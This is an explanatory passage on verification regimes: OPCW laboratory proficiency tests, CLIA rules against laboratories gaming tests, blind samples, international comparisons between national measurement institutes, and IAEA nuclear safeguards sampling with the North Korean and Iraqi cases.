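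A laboratory has 15 calendar days from the arrival of the samples to report. Under the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), it should identify each chemical with at least two different techniques that agree, and it must submit the supporting data. It gains a point for each chemical it identifies and loses one for each it misses. If an added chemical has broken down completely, the laboratory earns the point by identifying the breakdown product. A laboratory fails the whole test if it reports a chemical that is not in the sample and could not have formed there.

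The OPCW converts the results into letter grades. An A means that the laboratory identified every chemical with sufficient data, and a B means that it did so for all but one. A C means that it identified more than half of the chemicals, and a D means that it identified fewer than half. An F means that it reported a false positive, and an F* means that its report was late. The table shows grades from the OPCW's evaluations of the 55th test (2024), the 56th (2025), the 57th (2025) and the 58th (2026). It leaves out trial participants, who get no grade, and the two laboratories that help to run each test.

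| Test | Participants | A | B | C | D | F or F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55th, April–August 2024 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 56th, October 2024–March 2025 | 24 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 57th, April–August 2025 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 58th, October 2025–March 2026 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 78 grades, 42 (54 percent) were an A or a B. The share was 24 percent in the 57th test and 80 percent in the 58th. The chemicals and the participants change from one test to the next, so laboratories did not necessarily improve that much in half a year. The participants also include laboratories still trying to qualify, so the designated laboratories probably do better than these figures suggest.

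In the 58th test, 22 of the 25 participants reported all seven chemicals, but only 12 got an A. The other ten each gave at least one answer without enough data to support it. One of them, a Hungarian military laboratory, got a D because it had not supplied enough data for any of the seven. Requiring supporting data makes copying harder, since a laboratory that learned the list from a competitor would still need convincing measurements of its own.

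The penalty for a false positive is just as strict. In the 57th test, an Algerian laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals, which would normally have earned a B, but it got an F because it also reported one that was not there. It makes sense to treat a false alarm as worse than a miss when the organisation's findings can support an accusation of chemical warfare. The rule may also encourage laboratories to leave out findings they are unsure of.

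Laboratories that make errors must explain the cause and what they have done about it before they can enter another test. This does not always fix the problem quickly. In the 56th test, 16 of the 23 laboratories that reported on time missed the compound N,N-diisopropylethanimidamide. The 57th test included a closely related compound, and 11 of 16 laboratories missed it. Seven laboratories missed both. The few months between the tests may not have been long enough for them to develop a new procedure.

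### Keeping and losing designation

According to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory must be accredited and have taken part in at least three of the last five tests to become designated. Its three most recent grades must be three As, or two As and a B. It must then prove its competence again every calendar year. After a poor result, the OPCW can suspend the laboratory or withdraw its designation, and in either case it stops sending the laboratory real samples.

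The original rules were harsher. Under OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (1998), a laboratory lost its designation after a single C, or a second B in three tests. To regain it, the laboratory had to perform well in three consecutive tests, which takes at least a year when there are two tests a year.

The rule of three grades is demanding even for good laboratories. Suppose a laboratory has an 80 percent chance of an A in any test and a 15 percent chance of a B, and that its results are independent. Its chance of meeting the rule over three tests is

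0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.15 = 0.512 + 0.288 = 0.80

A good laboratory would therefore fail to meet the rule one time in five. A much weaker laboratory, with a 40 percent chance of an A and a 30 percent chance of a B, would meet it about 21 percent of the time. Three tests separate good laboratories from weak ones fairly well, but some weak laboratories will pass and some good ones will fail.

OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) lists 30 designated laboratories in 25 countries as of August 2024, with one suspended. By March 2026 there were 29 in 24 countries, with four suspended. The Algerian laboratory was no longer on the list. Four others, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had at least one C or D among their last three grades, which matches the number of suspensions.

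### What the tests cost

The OPCW publishes no price per laboratory, but staff time gives a rough idea of the cost. Two analytical chemists and a technician handled the OPCW's own run in 2000. If three people worked every weekday of the 15-day period, a test would take about 33 person-days. For 25 participants, that is roughly 825 person-days per round, about a fifth of what a year of greenhouse gas inventory reviews used to take. This estimate leaves out the chemicals, the instruments and the years of training that a laboratory needs before it can enter.

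The organisation also depends on volunteer laboratories, one to prepare and ship the samples and another to evaluate the reports. Each receives an A if it does the job properly, so neither has to enter the test it is helping to run. OPCW (2025) called for nominations for the 58th test by 26 September. The samples were due to leave South Korea on 24 October, participants discussed the preliminary grades on 10 February, and the final results came out on 19 March. OPCW (2025) was still inviting laboratories to fill gaps in the schedule for 2026 and 2027. In commercial schemes, the laboratories under test usually pay. Environment Agency Austria's *Proficiency testing scheme*, for example, lists a fee for each round, plus tax and shipping.

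In 2015 the OPCW's member states acknowledged that compulsory tests were "a significant burden" on laboratories that were also analysing real samples for the organisation. Under the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), a laboratory that does such work well can receive an A without taking the next test. The OPCW judges this work by checking whether the laboratory found the chemicals in control samples sent with the real ones. Of the 89 grades that the currently designated laboratories received in the six tests from 2023 to 2025, 16 were A grades awarded this way.

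These controls may be the best check in the system, because they test a laboratory during a real case. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* says that real samples arrive in three unmarked containers, which hold the real sample, a control and a blank. The proficiency tests of the time used two containers and told participants which was the blank. The laboratory wrote a mock report on a more realistic test, which it called the "Umpteenth" official test. The test format has since become more realistic. Slides from a 2026 event hosted by AFAD, Turkey's disaster agency, describe two sets of sample, blank and control for each participant.

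### Doing better on the test than in ordinary work

A laboratory knows when it is taking an OPCW test. This is less of a problem than it is for most laboratories, because the laboratory also knows when a real sample comes from the OPCW and will presumably take great care over both. Most laboratories handle thousands of routine samples and would find it too expensive to give each one the attention they give a test.

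The easiest way to improve a test result is to repeat the measurement. Suppose a laboratory's lead results are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 5 ppb, while the test calculates scores using σ = 2.5 ppb. A single measurement has a 68 percent chance of scoring between −2 and 2. If the laboratory measures the test sample four times and reports the average, the standard deviation falls to 2.5 ppb and the chance rises to 95 percent. Its customers, who get one measurement each, still receive the less reliable results. The laboratory can also give the sample to its best analyst or recalibrate the instrument beforehand. None of this involves inventing data, and staff may regard it as ordinary diligence.

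A laboratory can also ask another laboratory for the answer. The United States made this a serious offence for medical laboratories in the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). For many common tests, a laboratory must analyse five samples three times a year and usually get at least 80 percent right. Its regular staff must test these samples in the same way, and the same number of times, as patients' samples. They may not send the samples elsewhere for analysis, or discuss the results with other laboratories before the deadline. The person who did the test and the laboratory's director must both sign a statement that they handled the samples like any others.

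The original law required that a laboratory lose its certificate for at least a year if it intentionally sent a test sample to another laboratory. It also barred the laboratory's owners and operators from owning or running any medical laboratory for two years. A hospital could therefore lose its laboratory for sending out one sample.

The ban also conflicted with the instruction to treat test samples like patients' samples. Many laboratories routinely forward a patient's sample to a specialist laboratory when the first result is unclear. If an employee did the same with a test sample, it could count as an intentional referral, even if nobody had meant to cheat. In the inspection calculation, this is a very harmful false alarm.

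In December 2012 Congress passed the Taking Essential Steps for Testing Act. It kept the ban on forwarding test samples to another laboratory and stated that the duty to treat them like patients' samples does not extend to forwarding. But it let regulators decide whether to revoke a certificate, and let them impose lesser penalties instead of the two-year ban on owners. Regulations issued in 2014 reserve revocation for repeat offences and for laboratories that report another laboratory's result as their own. A laboratory that forwards a sample but reports its own result faces a fine, a compulsory plan of correction and, if it saw the other result before the deadline, a suspended or restricted certificate. These rules fit the penalty to the offence much better, but they do nothing about a laboratory that quietly measures the sample four times.

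### Samples disguised as routine work

Hiding the test avoids this problem. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, did this for the US Centers for Disease Control with 13 laboratories that tested urine for 262 methadone clinics. The laboratories received some samples openly as a proficiency test, while the clinics sent in others as if they came from patients.

Individual laboratories missed between 11 and 94 percent of the disguised samples containing barbiturates, and between 0 and 100 percent of those containing cocaine. False positives were less common for most drugs, but one laboratory reported methadone in 66 percent of the samples that contained none. A patient could have lost a place in treatment because of such a result. The laboratories did better on the samples they knew to be tests, and the researchers concluded that staff took greater care with them.

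Carelessness may not explain the whole gap. Clinics may have stored some disguised samples badly, and some laboratories may have used cheap methods that could not detect the lower concentrations. But patients' samples went through the same clinics and methods, so the disguised samples still gave a better picture of the service patients received than the declared samples, which showed what the laboratories were capable of. Results also varied widely between laboratories, and a clinic that saw only the declared scores would have had trouble telling the good ones from the bad.

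Blind samples soon became part of the work on accrediting drug-testing laboratories. For *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) sent open and blind samples to 50 commercial laboratories. Some samples contained drugs at levels typical of casual use, and others contained none. The laboratories had volunteered, so they were probably better than average, and they may have been more careful than usual if they knew that disguised samples were on the way. Although this extra care distorts a researcher's results, it is useful to a regulator, because a laboratory that cannot tell which samples are tests has to be careful with all of them.

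Blind tests are harder to organise. A real customer has to agree to submit the samples with believable paperwork, and somebody has to pay the laboratory's normal fee. The samples must also look ordinary, which is easier to arrange with urine than with a nerve agent. If the organiser uses the same clinic or bottles too often, the laboratory will eventually recognise the test samples.

A few disguised samples can expose fraud that declared tests miss. The Arizona laboratory that never analysed 30 percent of its samples could have passed any declared test by analysing the test samples. Suppose ten of its routine samples had been disguised tests, each containing a contaminant, and staff had reported a clean result for every sample they skipped. If they skipped samples at random, the chance that they would have analysed all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3 percent.

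## Comparing national measurement institutes

A proficiency test needs an organiser who can establish the right answer. For a national measurement institute, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States, often nobody is better placed to do this than the institute itself. It keeps the standards against which the country's other laboratories calibrate their instruments, directly or through a chain of intermediate laboratories. If its volt standard is slightly wrong, every laboratory that depends on it will have the same error, and a test among those laboratories will not reveal it. To detect such errors, the institute has to compare its standards with those of its counterparts abroad.

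### Accepting another country's certificates

These comparisons became a formal system because of trade. Many US regulators accepted an instrument only if its calibration could be traced to NIST, even when the manufacturer was in another country. Foreign manufacturers spent time and money meeting this requirement, and NIST received more requests from abroad than it wanted. *The CIPM MRA* (Henson, 2015) recounts that the institutes of the large trading nations began making bilateral agreements with NIST in the early 1980s, often after comparing standards. NIST could then advise a regulator that a foreign calibration was as good as NIST's own, though the regulator could still refuse it.

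Covering every pair of 38 countries would have taken 703 separate agreements, and small countries had too little trade for others to make an agreement with them a priority. On 14 October 1999 the directors of institutes from 38 countries, along with two international organisations, signed a single arrangement. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) had drawn up the text, *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), under which each institute recognises the others' standards and certificates within published limits. The arrangement gives regulators public evidence about a foreign institute's accuracy, but it is not a treaty and does not bind them.

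Henson describes a Korean manufacturer that was building two offshore oil platforms for use in Russia. The platforms had some 10,000 measuring instruments that needed a link to Russian national standards. Because both countries belonged to the arrangement, the Russian institute allowed the instruments to be calibrated in Korea. The Korean institute, which has an interest in showing that the arrangement is worthwhile, estimates that this saved $16 million.

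### How an institute gets a capability published

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, maintains a public database of what each institute can measure. Each entry, called a calibration and measurement capability, gives a quantity, a range and the uncertainty that customers can expect under normal conditions. Comparisons between institutes, quality systems and peer review support these claims.

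Comparisons provide the main technical evidence for the measurement capabilities that institutes claim. Key comparisons test the principal techniques in a field, and supplementary comparisons cover other needs. One comparison can support several capabilities, and BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023) states that comparisons and capabilities do not match one to one.

The quality system is the institute's set of procedures and records for keeping its everyday work reliable. It must meet the same international standard as a commercial calibration laboratory's system. The institute's regional organisation, such as EURAMET in Europe, must review the whole system at least every five years.

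In the peer review, experts from the institute's own region examine the claimed capability first, then experts from other regions do. BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024) gives other regions three weeks to say whether they want to review a claim. If they ask for changes, one negative vote on the revised version prevents publication. Reviewers who doubt a claim can ask to visit the institute, which normally pays for the visit. If the doubt concerns a published capability and the parties cannot agree on a visit within a year, the entry disappears from public view.

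### A key comparison from start to finish

BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the procedure. A committee of specialists decides what to compare, and a pilot institute runs the comparison. The pilot writes a protocol that describes the item, lists the main sources of uncertainty that everyone must assess, and proposes how to calculate the reference value. The protocol does not specify how each institute produces its own standard, because the comparison is meant to test whether standards produced in different ways agree.

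The item, called a travelling standard, might be a lamp or a microphone, and it has to stay stable through months of shipping and handling. The pilot measures it beforehand and again during the tour, so that any drift is not mistaken for a participant's error. When a single item goes from one institute to the next, the committee usually admits no more than three institutes per region, and the tour should take at most 18 months. Each participant pays for its own measurements, and the pilot normally pays for the travelling standard and for organising the comparison.

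Each institute sends its result to the pilot within six weeks of the end of its measurement period, with a full calculation of the uncertainty. The other participants do not see one another's results at this stage, but the pilot measures the item itself and also receives everyone else's results. Lodging its own result with a third party before opening the others would remove any suspicion that the pilot had adjusted its result after seeing theirs.

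If a result looks anomalous, the pilot asks the institute to check for numerical errors, without revealing the size or direction of the anomaly. An institute that knew its result was 0.06 too high could look for corrections that lowered it and stop once they added up to 0.06. Without that information, it has to check everything. An institute whose past results were too high can still guess what the pilot has noticed. If the institute finds no numerical error, its result stands.

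The pilot then circulates Draft A, a confidential report that gives each participant's name and result, along with the proposed reference value. From this point, an institute can correct typing and transcription errors but cannot withdraw a result because it looks bad. Participants can remove or change a value only if they all agree and something has clearly invalidated the comparison, such as a failure of the travelling standard. An institute that considers its result unrepresentative can ask for a new, separate comparison with another participant, but this does not erase the first comparison.

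The earlier and more lenient *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data* (Bich, Cox and colleagues, 2002) suggested that, before Draft A went out, the organisers could discuss discrepant results with the laboratories, accept corrected measurements and delete the results of laboratories willing to withdraw. This could produce a sounder reference value, but it would also make the institutes appear to agree more closely than they had.

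Once all participants accept Draft A, it becomes Draft B and goes to the committee for approval. BIPM then publishes the final report, with every institute's name beside its result.

### The degree of equivalence and the E_n ratio

The published outcome for each institute is its degree of equivalence. This consists of two numbers: the difference d between the institute's result and the reference value, and the uncertainty of that difference, U(d), at 95 percent confidence. Dividing one by the other gives the E_n ratio:

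E_n = d / U(d)

If E_n is between −1 and 1, the result agrees with the reference within the stated uncertainties; otherwise, the laboratory's claim fails.

Suppose a laboratory reports 10.06 ± 0.04, and an independent reference value is 10.00 ± 0.03, both at 95 percent confidence. The difference is 0.06, and its uncertainty combines the other two:

U(d) = √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05

E_n = 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2

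The laboratory's claim fails. If it had reported the same value with an uncertainty of ±0.10, U(d) would have been 0.104 and it would have passed with an E_n of 0.57. Unlike a z-score, which depends on a spread set by the organiser, E_n depends on the uncertainty that the laboratory claims. The test therefore detects overconfidence, and a laboratory with modest equipment can pass by reporting its larger uncertainty honestly.

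A single failure is weak evidence, because honest laboratories with correctly stated uncertainties will fail about 5 percent of the time. *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) describes a microphone comparison in which about 94 percent of the results from seven institutes agreed with the reference values within the uncertainties, close to the 95 percent expected from honest and competent laboratories.

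### When the laboratory helped to set the reference value

In most global key comparisons, the reference value is calculated from the participants' own results. It is usually a weighted mean, with each result x weighted by 1/u(x)², where u(x) is its standard uncertainty (about half the 95 percent uncertainty). A laboratory that claims half the uncertainty of another therefore gets four times the weight.

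This changes the formula for U(d). If a laboratory's result is too high, it pulls the mean up with it, so the difference between the two is smaller than it would be with an independent reference. The general rule for the variance of a difference is

u²(d) = u²(x) + u²(ref) − 2 × cov(x, ref)

The last term, the covariance, measures how far the two values move together. For a weighted mean it equals u²(ref), which leaves

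u²(d) = u²(x) − u²(ref)

When the reference is a weighted mean that includes the laboratory's own result, the plus sign in the earlier example becomes a minus sign. If the laboratory again reports 10.06 ± 0.04 and the reference is again 10.00 ± 0.03, then U(d) = √(0.04² − 0.03²) = 0.026, and E_n is about 2.3 instead of 1.2. Using the wrong formula can hide a failure. With a difference of 0.04, the formula for an independent reference gives an E_n of 0.8, which is a pass, while the correct formula gives 1.5, which is a failure.

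Leaving the laboratory out of the mean gives the same E_n. Its result had 56 percent of the weight, so the others must have averaged about 9.92 ± 0.045. The laboratory differs from them by 0.137, with a combined uncertainty of 0.060, which gives an E_n of 2.3. Possolo (2021), in *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2*, recommends such calculations as an extra check, partly because they show how much one laboratory influences the reference value.

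That influence can be a problem when a laboratory is overconfident. Suppose two laboratories report 10.00 ± 0.04 and a third reports 10.06 ± 0.01. The third gets 89 percent of the weight and pulls the reference value to 10.053, so the other two fail, each with an E_n of about −1.4. The third also fails, with an E_n of 2.0, but anyone looking only at the distances from the reference value would think it was the best of the three. Filliben, of NIST, strongly opposed using the weighted mean when the CCAUV, the committee for acoustics and vibration, discussed the guidelines in 2002, according to the committee's minutes.

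Bich and colleagues guard against this by testing whether the results scatter more than their stated uncertainties allow. The three results in the example clearly fail this test. If the laboratories cannot resolve the inconsistency, the organisers can base the reference on the median instead, which is 10.00 in the example. Only the overconfident laboratory then disagrees with the reference.

The choice of method can therefore decide who passes, which is a good reason to fix it before anyone has seen the results. Possolo argues against fixing it completely, because a statistician should look at the data before choosing a model. The proposed compromise is for participants to agree beforehand on how they will select the method, then select it once the results are in. This is sensible if the selection rule is specific, since a vague rule would let named institutes argue for whichever method suited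 them.

### After a failed comparison

When a result contradicts an institute's published capability, the pilot writes to the institute and copies in its regional organisation, which has 90 days to present a plan for correcting the problem. The institute can find and remove the cause, increase the uncertainty in its database entry, or withdraw the entry temporarily or permanently. If the plan has not solved the problem within six months of its detection, the regional organisation must ask for the entry to be "greyed out", which hides it from the public. BIPM deletes the entry if the institute has not had it reinstated within five years.

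In the example with the independent reference, the laboratory would have to raise its claimed uncertainty from 0.04 to at least 0.052, because √(0.052² + 0.03²) is 0.06, the size of the difference. The regional committee's chair has to confirm that the increase is large enough. Reducing the claimed uncertainty later requires the full two-stage review, so it is much harder for an institute to reduce it than to raise it.

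Failed comparisons can also lead to better measurements. In 2013 European institutes compared instruments that measure the electric charge carried by tiny airborne particles. Some results differed from the reference by more than the laboratories' stated uncertainties allowed. According to Salzenstein and colleagues, the participants reviewed their uncertainty calculations and found errors they had overlooked, including instrument noise and faulty sample flow rates. Key comparisons in 2017 and 2024 showed that many institutes had become more accurate and stated more realistic uncertainties.

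### The workload and the 2015 review

The arrangement grew faster than its founders expected. Directors of the leading institutes expected a heavy workload at first, but did not expect it to last 15 years. Newer members needed comparisons to prove their abilities, and established ones kept adding services. A few institutes did most of the work of running comparisons and reviewing claims. A workshop in October 2015 set up a working group to examine the problem.

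The group's report, CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016), aimed to stop the total effort from rising further. It recommended the limit of about three institutes per region and asked committees to use each comparison to support as many capabilities as they could justify. It also called for reviewers to concentrate on risky claims and for institutes to publish fewer, broader entries. Institutes were to judge themselves by the share of their services that the entries covered, because counting entries rewarded splitting one capability into many. The chemistry committee decided to keep its full review between regions because some regions did not yet have enough experts.

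In October 2019, BIPM launched a new database that handles the whole review online. Henson and Guliyeva report in *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA* that reviews became faster and involved less duplication, but give no figure for the working time saved. By then the database held over 1,700 comparisons and over 25,000 capabilities. The table combines Henson's earlier figures with those on BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* page in November 2026.

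| Date | Key comparisons | Supplementary comparisons | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2009 | 664 | 218 | just over 21,000 |
| Spring 2015 | 898 | 421 | 23,969 |
| November 2026 | 1,290 | 786 | 26,448 |

New key comparisons have averaged about 34 a year since 2015, down from about 40 before, so the review may have slowed them somewhat. The number of listed capabilities has grown by only 10 percent since 2015. This understates the growth in what institutes offer, because a single entry can now hold a table of uncertainties that would once have filled many entries.

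### Why overclaiming is a poor bet

An institute might be tempted to claim more precision than it has, since a small uncertainty brings prestige and customers. A single comparison is a weak deterrent. Suppose an institute's true uncertainty is ±0.08 but it claims ±0.04, and the reference has negligible uncertainty. The institute fails only if its error exceeds 0.04, which happens about 32 percent of the time. Over three independent comparisons, the chance of at least one failure rises to 68 percent, compared with about 14 percent for an honest institute.

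By the inspection calculation, a 32 percent chance of detection deters overclaiming only if the penalty is just over twice the gain. At 68 percent, a penalty of about half the gain is enough. Repeated comparisons can therefore make a mild penalty effective, as long as the gain does not keep growing in the meantime. But comparisons can be years apart. The committee for light measurement published one comparison of lamps in 2006, and the next of its kind dates from 2017.

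The formal penalty is mild, but publication adds to it because other institutes can see who failed, and some of them will review that institute's next claim. A failure can also affect the institute's customers. BIPM encourages the assessors of commercial laboratories to check that a laboratory's claimed uncertainty is consistent with that of the institute that calibrates its standards. If the institute has to increase its uncertainty, its customers may have to increase theirs or find another supplier.

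Institutes that review one another could be too lenient. The need for approval from other regions reduces this risk, and leniency is harder in a comparison than in a document review because participants record their results before they know what the results should be. The stakes are also fairly low, since a national institute rarely has to pay for new pipes if its result is too high, as a water utility might. The same safeguards may therefore not be enough where an organization could gain a great deal from a false result.

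The arrangement also checks only a small part of what goes into a reported number. Global key comparisons are for laboratories with "the highest technical competence", where specialists measure a carefully prepared item, knowing that it is a test. Regional comparisons extend the system to other national institutes, but not to the factories and utilities that eventually rely on their standards. The CIPM working group acknowledged that key comparisons cannot directly support every service an institute offers. The published uncertainties apply to a customer's instrument that is as good as the best available, and they normally exclude errors that arise while it is in transit.

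## Inspecting on site

Key comparisons show how well an institute can measure a carefully prepared item, whereas an inspector on site has to find out whether the material in a building matches what its owner reported. The most developed system of this kind is the nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material. In June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states (IAEA, 2025).

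### From the declaration to the conclusion

For a plant that stores plutonium in 200 cans, the state declares how much nuclear material is there, where it is and in what form, and then reports every change. Inspectors first compare the plant's records with the reports the state has sent to Vienna, and look for arithmetic errors, missing entries and shipments that the receiving plant recorded differently. This step resembles expert review, and false but consistent records would pass it.

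The inspectors then go into the store, where they count the cans and check their labels against the list. They pick some at random, weigh them and use radiation detectors to measure the plutonium inside without opening the cans. For a more accurate measurement, they take small samples from a few cans and send them to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or to partner laboratories in other countries.

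Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to pick up dust. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the cloths come in kits packed in a clean room to prevent contamination, and the inspectors work in pairs so that only one touches the cloth. Before going in, they wipe their hands and clothing so that the laboratory can later tell whether a suspicious particle arrived with the team. The laboratory can analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure their isotopes, the variants of an element that differ in mass, which show how someone enriched the uranium or produced the plutonium.

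Between visits, cameras film the store, and seals on the containers show whether anyone has opened them. As long as the seals are intact and the cameras have kept running, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's totals for 2025: nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 24,000 seals verified, nearly 1,000 samples collected and more than 2,800 satellite images bought. Each year the agency uses all this evidence to draw a conclusion about each state.

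### How many items to check

Measuring all 200 cans would take too long, so the inspectors need to know how many are enough. The glossary gives this rule:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of items to check, N the number in the store, d the number falsified and β the accepted chance of missing all the falsified ones. If inspectors check n items at random, they miss each falsified item with probability 1 − n/N, and they miss all d with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the rule.

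With N = 200, d = 10 and β = 0.05, the required sample size is 200 × (1 − 0.05^0.1) = 51.8, so the inspectors check 52 cans. If only one can is false, they have to check 200 × 0.95 = 190.

The value of d depends on how much removed material the agency wants to be able to detect. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, roughly what the agency thinks a first weapon would require. A thief has to empty ten cans to get that much if each holds 0.8 kilograms, but only one if each holds 8 kilograms, which more than triples the inspectors' work.

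The rule gives a slightly larger sample than necessary because inspectors do not check the same can twice. An exact calculation for the first example gives 51 cans instead of 52. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact method reduces the sample by at most three items in any case that matters for safeguards.

Its other assumptions matter more. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines one of them, that every item holds the same amount. If five of the 200 cans held 1.6 kilograms each, a thief could get 8 kilograms from those five, and a check of 52 cans would have only about a 78 percent chance of including one.

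The rule also assumes that inspectors recognise a false can when they measure it. If their instrument identifies only half of the false cans they select, the chance of detection in the first example falls from 95 to about 75 percent. A thief can make false cans harder to recognise by taking a little from each of many cans.

| How someone removes 8 kg | Cans falsified | Cans to check | Shortage in each false can |
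|---|---|---|---|
| Empties 10 cans | 10 | 52 | 100% |
| Takes half of the contents of 20 cans | 20 | 28 | 50% |
| Takes a tenth of the contents of 100 cans | 100 | 6 | 10% |

Inspectors therefore use a quick, rough measurement on many cans and an accurate, expensive one on a few.

The choice of β depends on what the inspection is for. In the first example of the inspection calculation, a chance of detection above 20 percent was enough to deter cheating. If ten cans out of 200 are false, checking five would give a 22 percent chance of detection, which meets that threshold. But neighbouring states want to know that the plutonium is still there, and a 22 percent chance would not reassure them.

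### When material goes missing on paper

Many plants handle powders and liquids, which nobody can count. Inspectors there rely on a material balance, which the operator draws up after a stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant opens the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400, ships 390 and closes with 105, then 5 kilograms are unaccounted for. Some difference is normal, because every measurement is uncertain and material sticks to pipes. A gap of 5 kilograms is unremarkable if its standard uncertainty is 3 kilograms.

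This uncertainty can hide a theft. If the agency investigates only gaps of more than 9 kilograms, three times the standard uncertainty, it has about a 37 percent chance of detecting the removal of 8 kilograms. Lowering the threshold to 6 kilograms raises the chance to 75 percent, but it also raises the false alarm rate from about one balance in 740 to one in 44. Detection is harder in larger plants. In a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year with an uncertainty of 1 percent, the standard uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the agency wants to detect.

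A thief who uses this method, which the glossary calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), can keep entirely truthful books. A thief can also remove material but leave it in the books, so that the balance looks perfect and only a new measurement of the containers can reveal the loss. An operator can also exaggerate the amounts discarded or lost as waste to bring the balance to a plausible figure. To guard against all three, the agency tests the declared gap, calculates the gap itself from inspectors' measurements, and watches both figures for trends over several years.

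### North Korea in 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, in a single campaign in 1990. It said the plutonium came from a few damaged fuel rods used in its small reactor at Yongbyon. To separate plutonium, a plant dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically, which leaves highly radioactive waste.

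Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the dust inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled the finished product. Albright (1994) reports in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that the plant was not equipped for sampling the most radioactive waste, so its technicians had to improvise. North Korean officials said that some of them received excessive doses of radiation.

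The dust contradicted the declared date. One isotope, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241, with half of it gone after about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives the plutonium's age:

age in years = ln(1 + americium-241 / plutonium-241) / 0.0485

A ratio of 5 percent means about one year, 10 percent about two and 16 percent about three. The agency's results pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

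The waste did not match the product either. Fuel that stays longer in a reactor contains a larger share of plutonium-240, so waste and product from the same rods should have the same share. The mismatch implied that the plant had processed other rods as well. The agency also calculated that the fuel had been in use for longer than North Korea said, so it would have contained more plutonium.

North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the new, and that the agency had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. According to Albright, some US and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the measurements in the glove boxes.

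Inspections began in May 1992 and inconsistencies started to appear in July, which is fast for a check on events from one to three years earlier. But the inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing. The amount was at most a few tens of grams if the extra fuel came from a research reactor, but could be kilograms if it came from the Yongbyon reactor. Albright gives a range of 6 to 13 kilograms, based partly on intelligence, and warns that such estimates may be high because nobody wanted to underestimate the danger.

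The waste could have resolved the question. Satellite photographs showed two apparent waste sites that someone had disguised shortly before inspections began. In September 1992 inspectors had visited one of them, a building that appeared to have one storey, but they had brought no equipment that could detect a hidden basement. Older photographs showed the building with two storeys, before earth was piled around the lower one.

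North Korea refused a second visit, saying that both sites were military and the agency was using another country's intelligence. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, which goes beyond the places and information covered by routine visits. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the agency's board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council (IAEA, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993).

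North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993. In spring 1994, however, it unloaded the reactor much faster than it had told the agency it would, and did not let inspectors select fuel rods from known positions in the core. Without the positions, inspectors could no longer use measurements to determine whether the rods had been in the core since the reactor started. According to the GAO (1998), the US Congress's audit office, North Korea was still blocking safeguards measures on the liquid waste tanks four years later.

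### Iraq and the plants that were not on the list

North Korea was caught through a plant it had declared, but Iraq kept its weapons programme out of its declarations. Before 1991 inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared stock of reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found it where it should be. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go wherever they wanted. They discovered a large secret programme, including plants for enriching uranium with electromagnets and work on centrifuges and weapon design. Some of this work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

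The earlier inspections had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, meaning that the declared material was there in the declared amount, but not whether it was complete, meaning that Iraq had no other nuclear material or activities. Extra sampling could not have revealed an undeclared plant, however small the inspectors made β, because they sample from a list of N items supplied by the party under inspection, and an undeclared plant is not on that list.

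Even the checks on declared material left time between visits when a state could divert it. Iraq later admitted that after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it had started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium for a weapon from its declared fuel. The war interrupted the programme, but if Iraq had worked quickly enough, it might have finished before the next visit revealed the loss. The agency therefore sets targets for how quickly it should detect a diversion as well as for the quantity it should detect. For highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect a diversion within one month.

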